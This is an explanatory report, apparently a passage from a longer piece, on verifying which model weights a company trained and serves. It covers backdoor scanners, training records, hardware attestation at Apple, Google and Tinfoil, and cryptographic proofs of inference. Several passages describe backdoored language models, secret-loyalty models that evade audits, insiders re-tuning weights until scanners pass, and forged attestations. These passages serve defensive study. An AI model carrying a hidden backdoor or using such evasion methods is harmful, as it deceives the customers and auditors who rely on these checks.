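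Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, went further and recovered part of the trigger, the phrase that sets off a backdoor, without running the model. The method's top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models with under 400 million parameters each. It did worse on eight models trained to evade it, where the trigger ranked first in at least one part of each model but not in the overall ranking.

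Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that the company tested on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Models tend to memorise the data used to insert a backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of that data and searches them for likely triggers. Microsoft reports few false alarms but says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

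Triggers that are not a fixed phrase are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The model generated 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. The researchers did not test the complete scanner.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests, with about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters. The researchers tried about 24,000 candidate triggers on each model they scanned and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger, which the researchers had put on the list themselves, came first in 14 of 28 cases, but in one of those cases 97% of random candidates also worked. Search methods that started without the trigger never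 found it, and an inspector trying every three-word phrase from a vocabulary of 24,000 words would have to test about 14 trillion candidates.

Questioning a model without examining its weights can fail to detect an alteration. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models trained to serve a particular party's interests in certain situations. Five questioning techniques detected none of them, even when the auditors knew which situations triggered the behaviour. Detection improved modestly once the auditors also knew whom the model served.

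These results suggest that a scan is worth running, especially on small models and adapters, but a clean result is weak evidence that a capable insider hasn't altered the weights. The insider can run the published scanners on the altered weights and keep changing the weights until they pass.

### Records of each training step

Companies can also record how they made the weights. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a system that would work like this at the start-up:

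1. Before training begins, the software hashes the data, the code and the settings.
2. The training runs in a protected part of the processor, which is meant to keep even the machine's operator from interfering.
3. At the end, the software hashes the new weights and signs a record of all the hashes with a key created inside the protected area.
4. The next step, such as fine-tuning, begins by checking that record and includes its hash in a record of its own.

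The records go into a modified version of Rekor, Sigstore's log. If someone swaps the weights between two steps, the hash of the second step's input will not match the hash of the first step's output. If someone changes the training code, the record will contain a different code hash. Comparing that hash with the approved code's hash could have exposed the kind of tampering that ByteDance alleges. But the records prove only which data and code produced the weights, so they would all be correct even if the company had approved data that contained a backdoor.

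Atlas added less than 8% to training time in tests that fine-tuned small models. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than training a large model from scratch. Spoczynski and colleagues say support for graphics processors, which do most of the computing in large-scale training, still had gaps. More than a year later, Zingg and colleagues found that researchers had shown this approach to work only for small models and fine-tuning. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

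### Checking a training transcript

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose a check that needs no special hardware. The company gives an auditor a transcript, which consists of the training data, the code and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The auditor then tests whether the data could have produced those copies.

The main test relies on the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, and Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

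average loss on texts kept out of training − loss on the text in question.

Suppose the company says it trained the model on a certain article between the fifth and sixth saved copies. In the fifth copy, the loss is 3.3 both for the article and for texts kept out of training, so memorisation is 0. In the sixth, the loss is 2.9 for the article and 3.2 for the other texts, so memorisation has risen to 0.3. If the company had invented the sixth copy or left the article out of training, the auditor would not expect this rise.

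The company must also derive the random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one bit of the data then changes the entire order, which makes it very hard to construct a false history that ends in the right weights. This requirement also leaves the trainer much less freedom to choose the random numbers, and the second proof by Goldwasser and colleagues depends on that freedom.

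Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The auditor can also retrain a suspicious segment, the stretch between two saved copies, and check whether the result is close to the copy the company reported. Rounding differences do not spoil this test because the match need not be exact, but retraining takes more computation. The main experiment, on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, had 18 segments. If one had been altered, an auditor who retrained two at random would have a one-in-nine chance of picking it.

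In one trial, the researchers added 5% undeclared computer code to the data for one segment. The memorisation test didn't detect it because an auditor can test only the texts the company declares. But the weights changed more than usual during that segment, and retraining that segment confirmed the discrepancy.

Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or small direct changes to the weights. A successful check is therefore good evidence that the company used most of the data it declared, but the check could easily miss 250 extra documents. The method also requires the auditor to see the company's most valuable secrets. It does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, because nobody can list that data in advance.

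### Two people to approve a signature

An easier precaution is to require two employees to approve the weights before the company signs them. At the start-up, the second person would hash the file on a separate machine and compare the result with the hash recorded at the end of training. Threshold signing can enforce the rule by giving each person part of the key. The second approval takes some staff time and another round of hashing.

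Requiring two people to approve the weights before signing stops one employee from swapping them after training, but it proves only that both people approved the same file. If the change happened during training, both hashes are of the altered weights. Two people at SolarWinds could likewise have approved the compromised Orion update in good faith. The second approval also adds no protection if both people read the hash from the same hacked machine or if an executive orders them both to sign. Requiring two people to approve changes to the training code and data would guard against a lone insider at an earlier stage.

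### What the log still adds

A log cannot prevent any of this, but it can help investigators later. Suppose a researcher discovers the backdoor in the translation model two years after its release. The log contains the file's hash and shows roughly when the start-up signed it. If anyone has kept the file, investigators can use the hash to confirm that it is the version the start-up released. The start-up cannot pass off a clean version as the original.

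The log can also help show when the weights were altered, if the company recorded a hash of each copy it saved during training. It can do this without publishing the weights. Suppose the company kept 1,000 copies and investigators now know the backdoor's trigger. They test the middle copy, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. About ten tests identify the first copy with the backdoor, as long as the backdoor stayed in place once it appeared. They can then ask who had access to the training system at that time.

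If the log contains only one entry for that version of the model, and customers' software refuses unlogged files, all customers received the same weights. A customer who suffers an attack can then rule out having been sent a specially made copy.

But an attacker can still use a shared flaw selectively. SecurityWeek reports that, among the SolarWinds customers who received the backdoor, the intruders sent more malware only to the few hundred that interested them. Similarly, every user of a model can have the same backdoor while the attacker triggers it against only one of them.

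## Can secure hardware show which weights a remote service has loaded?

Someone who uses an AI model through a website or an app has no file to hash, so the operator could sign and log one set of weights and run another. Some processors can partly address this by signing an attestation, which is a statement about the machine's start-up software. An attestation can also cover the weights, but only if the operator sets up the machine to include them, as the AI hosting company Tinfoil does. Apple and Google keep public records of the software on their much larger services, but these are not the same as records of the weights.

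### From the chip's key to the user's check

Suppose the start-up now offers its translation model online, on a machine it rents from a cloud company. A customer wants to be sure the machine runs the software the start-up published.

1. The chip's maker puts a secret key in each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software and its settings. The result is the measurement.
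3. The software creates a new key pair in a protected area of memory. The chip encrypts this area so that even the cloud company's staff cannot read it.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement and the new public key.
5. The customer's software checks the certificate and the signature, and compares the measurement with the one the start-up published. It then encrypts the request with the new public key.

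The new key ensures that only the machine that produced the report can read the request. Otherwise, the cloud company could pass on a genuine report from one machine and answer from another.

The measurement identifies a program but does not show what the program does. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) demonstrated this with a small imitation of an attested photo service. Two programs processed the same 27 photographs and returned identical images. Both were in the test log and passed the customer's checks. But one also kept about 48 kilobytes of data, from which the researchers could almost perfectly reconstruct the small image it had processed.

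The two programs had different measurements, so anyone reading the log would have known there were two to examine, but the customer's software checked only whether the measurement was in the log. An operator could likewise log a program that loads different weights for certain customers, and every attestation would still be correct.

### Weights that load after start-up

A machine usually reads a model's weights from disk after it has started, too late for the measurement to include them. Suppose the software has the hash 52 and the weights have the hash 31. A report on the software alone contains 52, whichever weights the machine loads later. If the start-up settings include the hash of the weights, the measurement combines the two hashes. The toy arithmetic from the eight-entry log (3 times the left hash plus 7 times the right, keeping the last two digits) gives 73. If the settings instead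 included the hash of altered weights, 34, the result would be 94.

The settings only state which weights the machine should load, so the software also has to enforce them. Tinfoil (2026) describes a free tool called Modelwrap that does both:

1. Modelwrap downloads a particular version of a model and packs it into a read-only disk image.
2. It divides the image into blocks of 4 kilobytes and builds a Merkle tree over them, which gives a root hash of 32 bytes.
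3. The operator puts the root hash in the machine's start-up settings, so the chip's measurement covers it.
4. Whenever the software that runs the model reads a block, the Linux operating system hashes the block and checks it against the root. If they do not match, the read fails.

The last step uses a Linux feature that Android phones have used since 2013 to detect changes to their system files. The feature checks data every time it is read, which protects against a cloud company that changes the disk after the software has verified a signature.

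This tree is flatter than the ones in transparency logs. A block holds 4,096 bytes and a hash takes 32, so 128 hashes fit in one block, and each level is 1/128 the size of the level below. The extra storage is therefore 1/128 + 1/128² + … = 1/127 of the model's size, or just under 0.8%. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks and needs about 1.1 gigabytes of hashes in four levels.

Tinfoil's own measurements agree with the 0.8%. The company also reports that loading a model from a fast drive takes about 80% longer when none of the data is in memory yet, so a ten-minute load would take 18 minutes. This delay occurs once each time the server starts, and the model then answers at full speed. A newer version of Linux should reduce the delay, since Tinfoil says it speeds up these reads by about 35%. Preparing the image is a separate, one-time job, which took 13 minutes and 25 seconds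 for Kimi K2, a 554-gigabyte model. Nobody else appears to have published measurements of Modelwrap.

If the model is public, anyone can download the same version, run Modelwrap and compare the root hash with the one in the attestation. The root hash covers a packed disk image, so it differs from the file hashes in an OMS signature. To connect an attested service to a model signature in Sigstore's log, someone has to repeat the packing. If the weights are secret, customers can check that the root hash stays the same over time, but they can't tell which weights it represents.

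Modelwrap checks only the bytes on the disk. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) mentions an attack called Sleepy Pickle, which swaps a model's weights as the software loads them. The attack exploits pickle, a file format that can contain instructions as well as numbers. If the operator packed a pickle file containing this attack, every disk read would match the root hash even though the weights in memory changed. Customers therefore need to know that the packed files are in a safe format and that the attested software loads weights only from the checked disk.

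### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses Private Cloud Compute (PCC) for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. The user's device checks each machine's attestation and encrypts the request only for machines whose measurements match a release in a public log. In its June 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promised to publish the software within 90 days of its log entry, so outsiders may have to wait up to three months to examine a newly logged release.

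PCC is also meant to stop an attacker from steering one person's requests to a compromised machine. An outside company relays each request and hides the device's network address. The request carries a single-use token that does not identify the user. Apple's load balancer, which suggests machines to the device, receives no information identifying the user. An attacker would have to control both the relay and the load balancer to steer requests by network address.

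Suppose an attacker has tampered with one machine in 1,000 so that it still passes every check. If requests go to machines at random, the victim has to send about 700 before there is an even chance that at least one has reached the tampered machine. That machine also handles about a thousandth of everyone else's requests, so other people might notice something wrong. Low odds made random checks a weak defence against a hub that altered one customer's download, but here they make it harder for the attacker to target one customer.

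The protection is incomplete because the machine must decrypt a request to answer it. A tampered machine could search the text for the victim's name and use altered weights only for that request.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and confirmed that it uses the published protocol. They also found differences between Apple's documents and the live service. In the published source code, PCC machines check the signature on one of the tokens that come with a request, but the live service accepted tokens after the researchers had overwritten the signature with zeros. They concluded that the check exists but that Apple has not switched it on. If so, a setting changed what the machines do, and reading the code would not have revealed it.

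Outsiders also cannot compile Apple's source code and get the same program that appears in the log, because Apple does not offer reproducible builds and has published only part of the code. They have to study the compiled programs, which is slower but can still reveal flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a serious flaw in PCC's start-up software that a researcher found with Apple's public research tools.

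### Does Apple's log cover the weights?

In its 2024 announcement, Apple promises to log the measurements of "all code running on PCC". It separately promises to give code and "model assets" the same integrity protection as the system files on a Mac. This protection should make a machine reject weights altered without Apple's approval, but it would not show outsiders whether Apple itself had approved different weights, willingly or under a court order.

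Apple's later documents do not clearly fill this gap. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* says researchers can check the log, download the programs in each release and run them on their own computers with "demonstration models". It does not offer them the weights used in Apple's data centres. The contents list of Apple's security guide, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, includes a chapter on settings and "cloud-distributed assets" that affect how a machine behaves after it starts. These assets could include weights, but the list does not show whether each asset has a log entry.

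Apple appears to have promised a public record of the code but not of the weights. Dittmar and colleagues repeated some of their questions to check whether the model had changed during their tests, which ran from December 2025 to early March 2026, and got the same results. Apple had announced a new model in January, and the matching results are reasonable evidence that it had not yet installed that model. However, slightly altered weights could also have given the same answers.

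### Google's Private AI Compute and other services

Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) states that the company publishes hashes of the service's application programs before those programs handle any requests. The brief does not commit Google to doing the same for the weights of the Gemini models the service runs.

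At launch, Google's own systems checked most of the attestations. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, an audit by the security company NCC Group (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), describes the process. The user's device encrypts its request with a public key that came with Google's software. A Google system called Keystore holds the matching private key and uses it only for a server with a valid authorisation. Another Google system, Borg Prime, issues the authorisation after checking the server's attestation. The device therefore relies on Google to check the attestation, whereas an Apple device itself compares the measurement with the log.

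Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design protects users well against a single dishonest employee but not against Google as a whole, which could make Borg Prime authorise a modified server. The audit took 100 person-days but did not cover the AMD-based platform that protects many of the servers. Auditors needed access to Google's internal systems to compare programs with the log, so an outsider could not have repeated the work. The auditors also could not tell whether some packages of settings were missing from the log.

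Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory*, reports that in September 2026 Google published a tamper-proof public record of the service's server software and the results of an independent audit. Users' devices will be able to verify the software before they send personal data. That would remove the largest difference from Apple's design, but Pogorelec does not mention weights.

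| Service | Public record | Who checks the attestation | Are the weights covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | Settings with the root hash of the weights | The customer's software | Yes, as the machine reads them from disk |
| Apple PCC | All code | The user's device | Apple promises integrity protection but not a log entry |
| Google Private AI Compute, at launch | Hashes of application programs | Mostly Google's internal systems | Google's brief does not promise it |

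Other companies are building services of this kind. Sun's *Private AI* presents a TikTok design meant to keep even the operator from seeing users' data. Meta has a private AI cloud, but *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that, like Apple, it lacks fully reproducible builds. Google has announced a version of its AI chips for customers who want this protection for their own models, although TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that key security details remain unpublished. Most of these services aim to keep users' data private, which an operator can do without disclosing which weights it runs. That probably explains why the public records concentrate on code.

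### Someone who can open the machine

Attestation is supposed to be reliable even if the machine's owner is dishonest. In autumn 2025, two academic groups showed that someone who can open the machine can defeat attestation with cheap equipment.

Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, broke protections on both Intel and AMD chips with a circuit board that cost about $50. The board sat between the processor and its DDR4 memory, an older type, and could secretly redirect data. TEE.fail, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, worked on the current type, DDR5, with less than $1,000 of equipment that recorded the traffic between processor and memory. The chips encrypt this traffic, but the same data at the same address always looks the same after encryption, and the researchers used these repeated values to work out keys that Intel chips use for attestation.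 They could then forge attestation reports and make an NVIDIA graphics processor seem protected when it was not.

Both attacks require physical access to the machine and control of its system software, so a data centre technician with administrator rights could carry them out, but an employee with only remote access could not. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind.

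An attacker with a stolen attestation key could defeat Modelwrap by signing a report with the expected root hash while an ordinary machine ran other weights. The forged report would match the public record, so nobody could detect the substitution by reading a log. The attacker might not need to open the machine that serves the victim. A report normally does not show where a machine is, so a key from any genuine chip of the right type could be enough until the manufacturer revoked it.

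Apple designed PCC with attackers who can open a machine in mind. Staff photograph each server's components at high resolution before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors further checks at the data centre. Each server then gets its own certificate, and users' devices reject servers without one, so a key from a chip bought elsewhere would not work. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over this process for the year to April 2026, according to Apple's *SOC 3* (2026).

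These precautions became more important in June 2026, when Apple began to run some PCC requests in Google's data centres on Intel and NVIDIA chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple also keeps an append-only record of all the Google hardware in the system. For parts that could leak users' data, it adds, attestation depends on keys from at least two independent manufacturers, so someone who extracted an Intel key would also need to defeat a second company's chip. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple also continues to run PCC on its own chips.

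A state, unlike a technician, can order a chip's manufacturer to help, a risk raised by a commenter quoted in InfoQ (2025). *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative on ordinary server chips, objects that in Apple's original design the operator and the maker of the trusted chip are essentially the same party. One order to Apple could therefore cover the chips, the software and the log. Using Google's data centres spreads control of the hardware among several companies, but they are all American, and Apple still approves all the software. An order to approve a different program should at least leave a log entry, but an order to approve different weights might not.

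Anderson and colleagues argue that no practical design can remove this dependence on the hardware's maker, who can always build in a hidden way to extract data. Computing on encrypted data would avoid this dependence in theory, but it is far too slow for modern AI models.

A broken signature algorithm would let an attacker forge attestations without opening any machine. Anderson and colleagues found that Google signed the programs in its log with P-256, the elliptic curve now in doubt. Google can change those signatures with a software update, but a key built into a chip can be much harder to replace, as manufacturers found when their Boot Guard keys leaked.

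## How can a user check which model produced an answer?

Someone who can open a server and extract its chip's secret key can forge an attestation for altered weights, so researchers have looked for checks that do not depend on a chip. The strongest is a cryptographic proof that a specific set of weights produces a given answer, but generating one takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much computing as processing the text normally. Methods that need less computing prove or repeat only some of the computation, or look for statistical changes in a model's answers. They are good at catching a provider that has switched everyone to a cheaper model, but worse at catching a small change made for one customer.

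### Checking a calculation without repeating it

Multiplying tables of numbers takes up most of a language model's running time. Suppose a provider multiplies a table of weights, A, by a table, B, that represents the customer's text, and reports the result, C.

| A (weights) | B (text) | C (result) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 2, 0 | 4, 6 |
| 3, 4 | 1, 3 | 10, 12 |

To check C, the customer picks two random numbers, say 1 and 5. Multiplying the first number in each row of B by 1 and the second by 5, then adding, gives 2 and 16. Doing the same to the rows of A with 2 and 16 gives 34 and 70. The rows of C, with 1 and 5, also give 34 and 70, so the customer accepts C. If the provider had reported 13 instead of 12, the rows of C would have given 34 and 75, and the customer would have rejected it.

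With such small tables, the check saves nothing. For two tables of 1,000 by 1,000, it takes 3 million multiplications instead of a billion.

A provider that knew the random numbers in advance could cheat by reporting, for example, 15 and 11 in the last row, which also gives 70. It must therefore commit to C before anyone chooses the numbers. Proof systems usually calculate the numbers from a hash of the committed values, so the provider cannot pick convenient ones. These systems also let the customer make the check without having A, by tying each calculation to the provider's previously published commitment to the weights.

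### FlashProve

Anthropic released an open-source prototype of such a system, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions two threats. A routing service, which passes requests on to other companies' models, may secretly use a cheaper model, and an attacker may tamper with the answer on its way to the user. For the start-up's translation model, FlashProve would work like this:

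1. The start-up publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them.
2. A customer sends a text and receives a translation.
3. The start-up's software produces a proof that the committed weights give this output for this input.
4. The customer's software checks the proof against the commitment, without a graphics processor and without seeing the weights.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the commitment took about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. For a request of 1,024 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), the proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. One high-end graphics processor can prove about 110 tokens a second, so proving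 the whole request takes a little over nine seconds.

Earlier systems were far slower. One called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). In a talk described in *AViD Workshop 2026*, an overview of research on verifying AI, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois said this gap had been closing for two years. Real-time proofs for the largest models are becoming plausible.

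Generating proofs still takes much more computation than running the model. FlashProve used about 72 times as much graphics processor time as vLLM, a popular program for running models, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that these ratios are relative to the time vLLM takes to process a prompt. Writing an answer one token at a time uses a processor less efficiently than reading a prompt, so the ratio would probably be lower for a service that writes long answers.

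FlashProve has other limits:

- It handles at most 1,024 tokens, and only models of the mixture-of-experts type, which use a fraction of their weights for each token.
- By default, a proof covers a single token, the one that the model ranks highest after reading the text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard.
- It does not check random choices between words, and if the provider cuts a reply short, the rest passes as a complete reply.
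- Anthropic proved the protocol's security with the proof checker Lean, but does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the fast software all match.

Anthropic describes the software as an unmaintained research project and has not announced any plan to use it for Claude. Unlike zkLLM, an earlier system that relies on elliptic curves, FlashProve builds its proofs from hashes, so breaking elliptic-curve cryptography would not by itself let anyone forge them.

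### Why ordinary answers fail

FlashProve's proofs use exact whole numbers, whereas ordinary software rounds fractions at every step. Anthropic therefore had to convert Maverick to a version that uses only whole numbers, which sometimes produces different words. Ticong reports that Anthropic's researchers compared this version with 192 stored replies from ordinary serving, and that none of the replies matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position.

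Small differences are enough to explain this. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, cites Anthropic's finding that the two versions of the model differ at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each token had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, the probability that a 100-token reply would match throughout would be 0.932¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 1,100. An honest company that served the usual version would fail the strict check almost every time, so it has to give customers the whole-number version if it wants to offer proofs.

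Solberg's own system, Sable, gives an idea of how much that would reduce accuracy and speed. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, answered 81.8% of questions correctly on a standard knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original. When handling 32 requests at once, it generated text at 79% of the speed of an ordinary 8-bit version.

Sable can prove a complete reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop, and it handles up to 16,384 tokens of text. Proving 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds and cost about 6.4 cents, but the proof was 135 megabytes. Each proof also leaks a little information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

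### A valid proof for a hollow model

A proof connects an answer to the committed weights, but if those weights are secret, outsiders do not know what the company has committed to. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows how a company could use this to pass off a small model as a large one.

Each layer of a typical language model adds its result to its input. In simplified form,

output = input + W₂ × f(W₁ × input),

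where W₁ and W₂ are weights and f is a fixed function. If the input is 5 and W₂ is 0, the output is also 5, whatever W₁ contains. A company could take a model with 32 layers, add 32 layers of this kind and announce a model with 64. All the equations would hold, so its proofs would be valid, but it could skip the added layers whenever it answered a customer. Gong and colleagues also found a way to make layers look several times wider than the part that does the work. Neither method requires any training, and the answers are the same as the small model's.

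The attack does not apply to public weights, since anyone can inspect those. It is also not a substitution, because the hollow model is the one the company committed to. It does cheat customers who pay extra for a large model. But if an outside evaluator tests the committed model, and customers then receive proofs for the same commitment, they know they are getting the model the evaluator tested, whatever its size. Infobae lists this among the uses that Anthropic suggests. The evaluator could still miss a backdoor, as with weights altered before signing.

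### Proving only part of the calculation

In *FlashProve-Next*, independent researcher Song (2026) proposes a system, separate from Anthropic's, that avoids the need for the whole-number version. The provider runs its normal model and records the intermediate results. It then commits to the record and proves that randomly chosen parts of it are correct, within the rounding error its software normally produces.

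If half the work is wrong, 105 random samples all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The chance has to be tiny because a dishonest provider can throw away a failed proof and try again with different random numbers. Even with 2⁶⁴ tries, its overall chance of success would be at most about 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, or less than one in a trillion. Song draws samples from three groups, and more samples are needed when a smaller share of the work is wrong.

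| Share of wrong work that the provider cannot hide | Samples in each group | Total samples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 |
| 20% | 327 | 981 |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 |

The default threshold is 50%, so a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still produce valid proofs. Song chose this setting to catch common ways of saving money, such as sending requests to a cheaper model, which makes nearly all of the computation wrong. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require about 6.6 times as much proving work.

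A provider could add a backdoor for one customer without saving money or changing much of the calculation. Suppose the altered weights make 2% of the work in one group wrong. The probability that all 105 samples miss the errors is 0.98¹⁰⁵, or 12%, so the provider would need about eight attempts to get a valid proof. Song excludes small tampering by a provider that has run the full calculation. The system is also at an early stage. In a mode with a weaker guarantee, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of graphics processor time.

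### Auditing some of the answers

A provider can also save money by proving an answer only when someone asks. In a commit-and-audit scheme, the provider sends each answer with a short commitment to its record of the calculation. If the customer later requests an audit, the provider must produce evidence that matches the commitment, so it cannot invent a new record.

The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, working with the company LambdaClass, has designed CommitLLM, a scheme of this kind for open models. It lets the provider keep using its normal serving software. The center considers statistical fingerprints too easy to fool and says full proofs take too much computing for production use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) also proposes lighter proofs because existing ones add so much computing.

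Full proofs can also work this way. Gong and colleagues point out that a provider can answer immediately and produce a proof later if someone selects that answer for an audit. If proving takes 70 to 95 times as long as processing the text, auditing 1% of answers adds 70% to 95% to the total computing time, while proving every answer would add 70 to 95 times the original amount.

Auditing only a sample of answers reduces the protection for a single victim. If audits cover a random 1% of answers and a customer receives 20 altered ones, the chance that at least one is audited is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A customer who can choose which answers to audit has a better chance, because they can pick those that look suspicious. The provider must not know which requests will be audited before it answers, or it could use the genuine weights for those and the altered weights for the rest.

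Some schemes rely on an auditor who has the weights. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compresses the model's intermediate results into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. This comes to about 8 kilobytes for 1,024 tokens, less than a two-thousandth of the size of a FlashProve proof. The auditor runs the text through the genuine weights and checks whether the intermediate results are close enough to the compressed ones. In the researchers' tests, this caught every change of model, prompt or number format, with no false alarms. A backdoor that stays inactive on most texts is a smaller change than those tested.

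### Running the request again

An auditor who has the weights can run the same request again and compare the answers. Song notes that this also requires the seed, which is the number that determines the model's random choices, and the full text that the model received, including any hidden instructions. Customers of a closed model have only their own part of that text, so the auditor would have to be the company or someone it trusts.

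Even with random choices switched off, ordinary software can give different answers to the same question. As in training, rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can vary with the number of other requests the server is handling. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines sent one question to an open model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. They then rewrote the software so the order no longer depended on the load, and all 1,000 answers were identical. Thinking Machines and the Chinese company DeepSeek have since used repeatable software to train models. Thinking Machines puts the slowdown at about 5%, which does not seem a strong reason to avoid such software.

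Solberg's whole-number software is also repeatable, because adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order and the software does all its rounding at fixed points. In either case, a single different token would be good evidence that the provider had used other weights, text, settings or software.

Most services do not yet work this way, so an auditor needs to allow for some harmless differences. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues designed Token-DiFR to do this. It compares the provider's tokens with those a trusted copy of the model would choose from the same seed.

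Suppose the start-up's model translates "hello" as "bonjour" 60% of the time, "salut" 30% and "allô" 10%. The seed produces a random number between 0 and 1. The genuine model outputs "bonjour" if the number is below 0.6, "salut" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "allô" if it is above 0.9. The altered weights change these chances to 75%, 20% and 5%, which moves the boundaries to 0.75 and 0.95. If the number is 0.72, the genuine model outputs "salut" and the altered one outputs "bonjour".

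The two models disagree whenever the number is between 0.6 and 0.75 or between 0.9 and 0.95, which is 20% of the time. Ten requests with different seeds would have an 89% chance of revealing at least one disagreement. If the number were 0.6001, rounding alone could explain a different word, so the method gives little weight to disagreements this close to a boundary.

In tests with 300 tokens, the method could tell a 4-bit quantized model from the original with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The provider must not be able to choose the seed, because it could try different seeds until the genuine model produced the answer the provider wanted.

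### Tests that use only the answers

Without the weights or the seed, a customer can still ask the same questions many times and compare the answers with a trusted sample. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed this method, called model equality testing, in 2024. Their test measures how similar the two sets of answers are as strings of characters. With about ten answers to each prompt, it detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. When they tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's own weights. Quantization or a software fault could cause such a difference, so the result does not show that anyone meant to deceive customers.

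These tests need many more answers than a comparison with a known seed. In the translation example, a customer who asks 100 times expects about 60 answers of "bonjour" from the genuine model, and chance would typically move that figure by about five, so getting 75 would be suspicious. But if the provider uses the altered weights for only one request in ten, the share of "bonjour" rises from 60% to only 61.5%, and the customer would need nearly 10,000 answers for equally strong evidence. Song likewise says that cheap substitutions are undetectable from the text alone if the provider makes them rarely enough.

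Even thousands of answers will not reveal a backdoor unless one of the questions contains its trigger.

Some providers also send information about their systems with each answer. In 2023 OpenAI introduced system_fingerprint, a short code meant to help developers notice server changes that might affect the answers. Customers can use it to detect an announced or accidental change, but an unchanged code is no evidence against deliberate substitution, because OpenAI writes the code itself and customers can't calculate it from the weights.

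### Altered weights for one customer

Suppose the start-up secretly serves one customer a version of its translation model that mistranslates contracts mentioning a particular company, and serves everyone else the genuine model.

| Method | What the checker needs | When it exposes the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, strict setting | The genuine commitment and a proof | When the alteration changes a token that the proof covers |
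| FlashProve-Next | The genuine commitment and a proof | Reliably only when the alteration affects a large share of the calculation |
| Commit-and-audit | The commitment sent with the answer, and the genuine weights or a commitment to them | When someone audits a mistranslated contract |
| Token-DiFR | The genuine weights, the full text and the seed | When someone reruns a mistranslated contract |
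| Model equality testing | Many answers and a trusted sample | When the test includes contracts that mention the company |
| system_fingerprint | Nothing | Only if the start-up reports the change |

FlashProve gives the best protection here because its proof is about the answer rather than the machine. The start-up could use the altered weights all day. For most texts, they would give the same translation as the genuine weights, so the start-up could use the genuine weights to produce a valid proof. It could not do so for the mistranslated contract, because the genuine weights would have translated it correctly. However, the customer has to insist on a proof for every answer. Otherwise, the start-up could blame a technical fault for the missing one.

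Attestation would also cover every answer, and at far less cost, but only as long as nobody has defeated the chip.

None of these proofs protects a customer who has the wrong commitment. The start-up could give the victim a commitment to the altered weights, and every proof would then succeed. Ticong advises customers to get the commitment from a trusted party, not from the service they are checking. A public log with witnesses could help, because the false commitment would have to appear where other people could see it.

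Even then, FlashProve's commitments would be hard to monitor. They contain random numbers that hide the weights, so two commitments to the same weights look different. A service that handles 16 million requests a day would have to publish a new one every day. Outsiders could not tell whether the weights had changed unless the company also proved that the old and new commitments were to the same weights.

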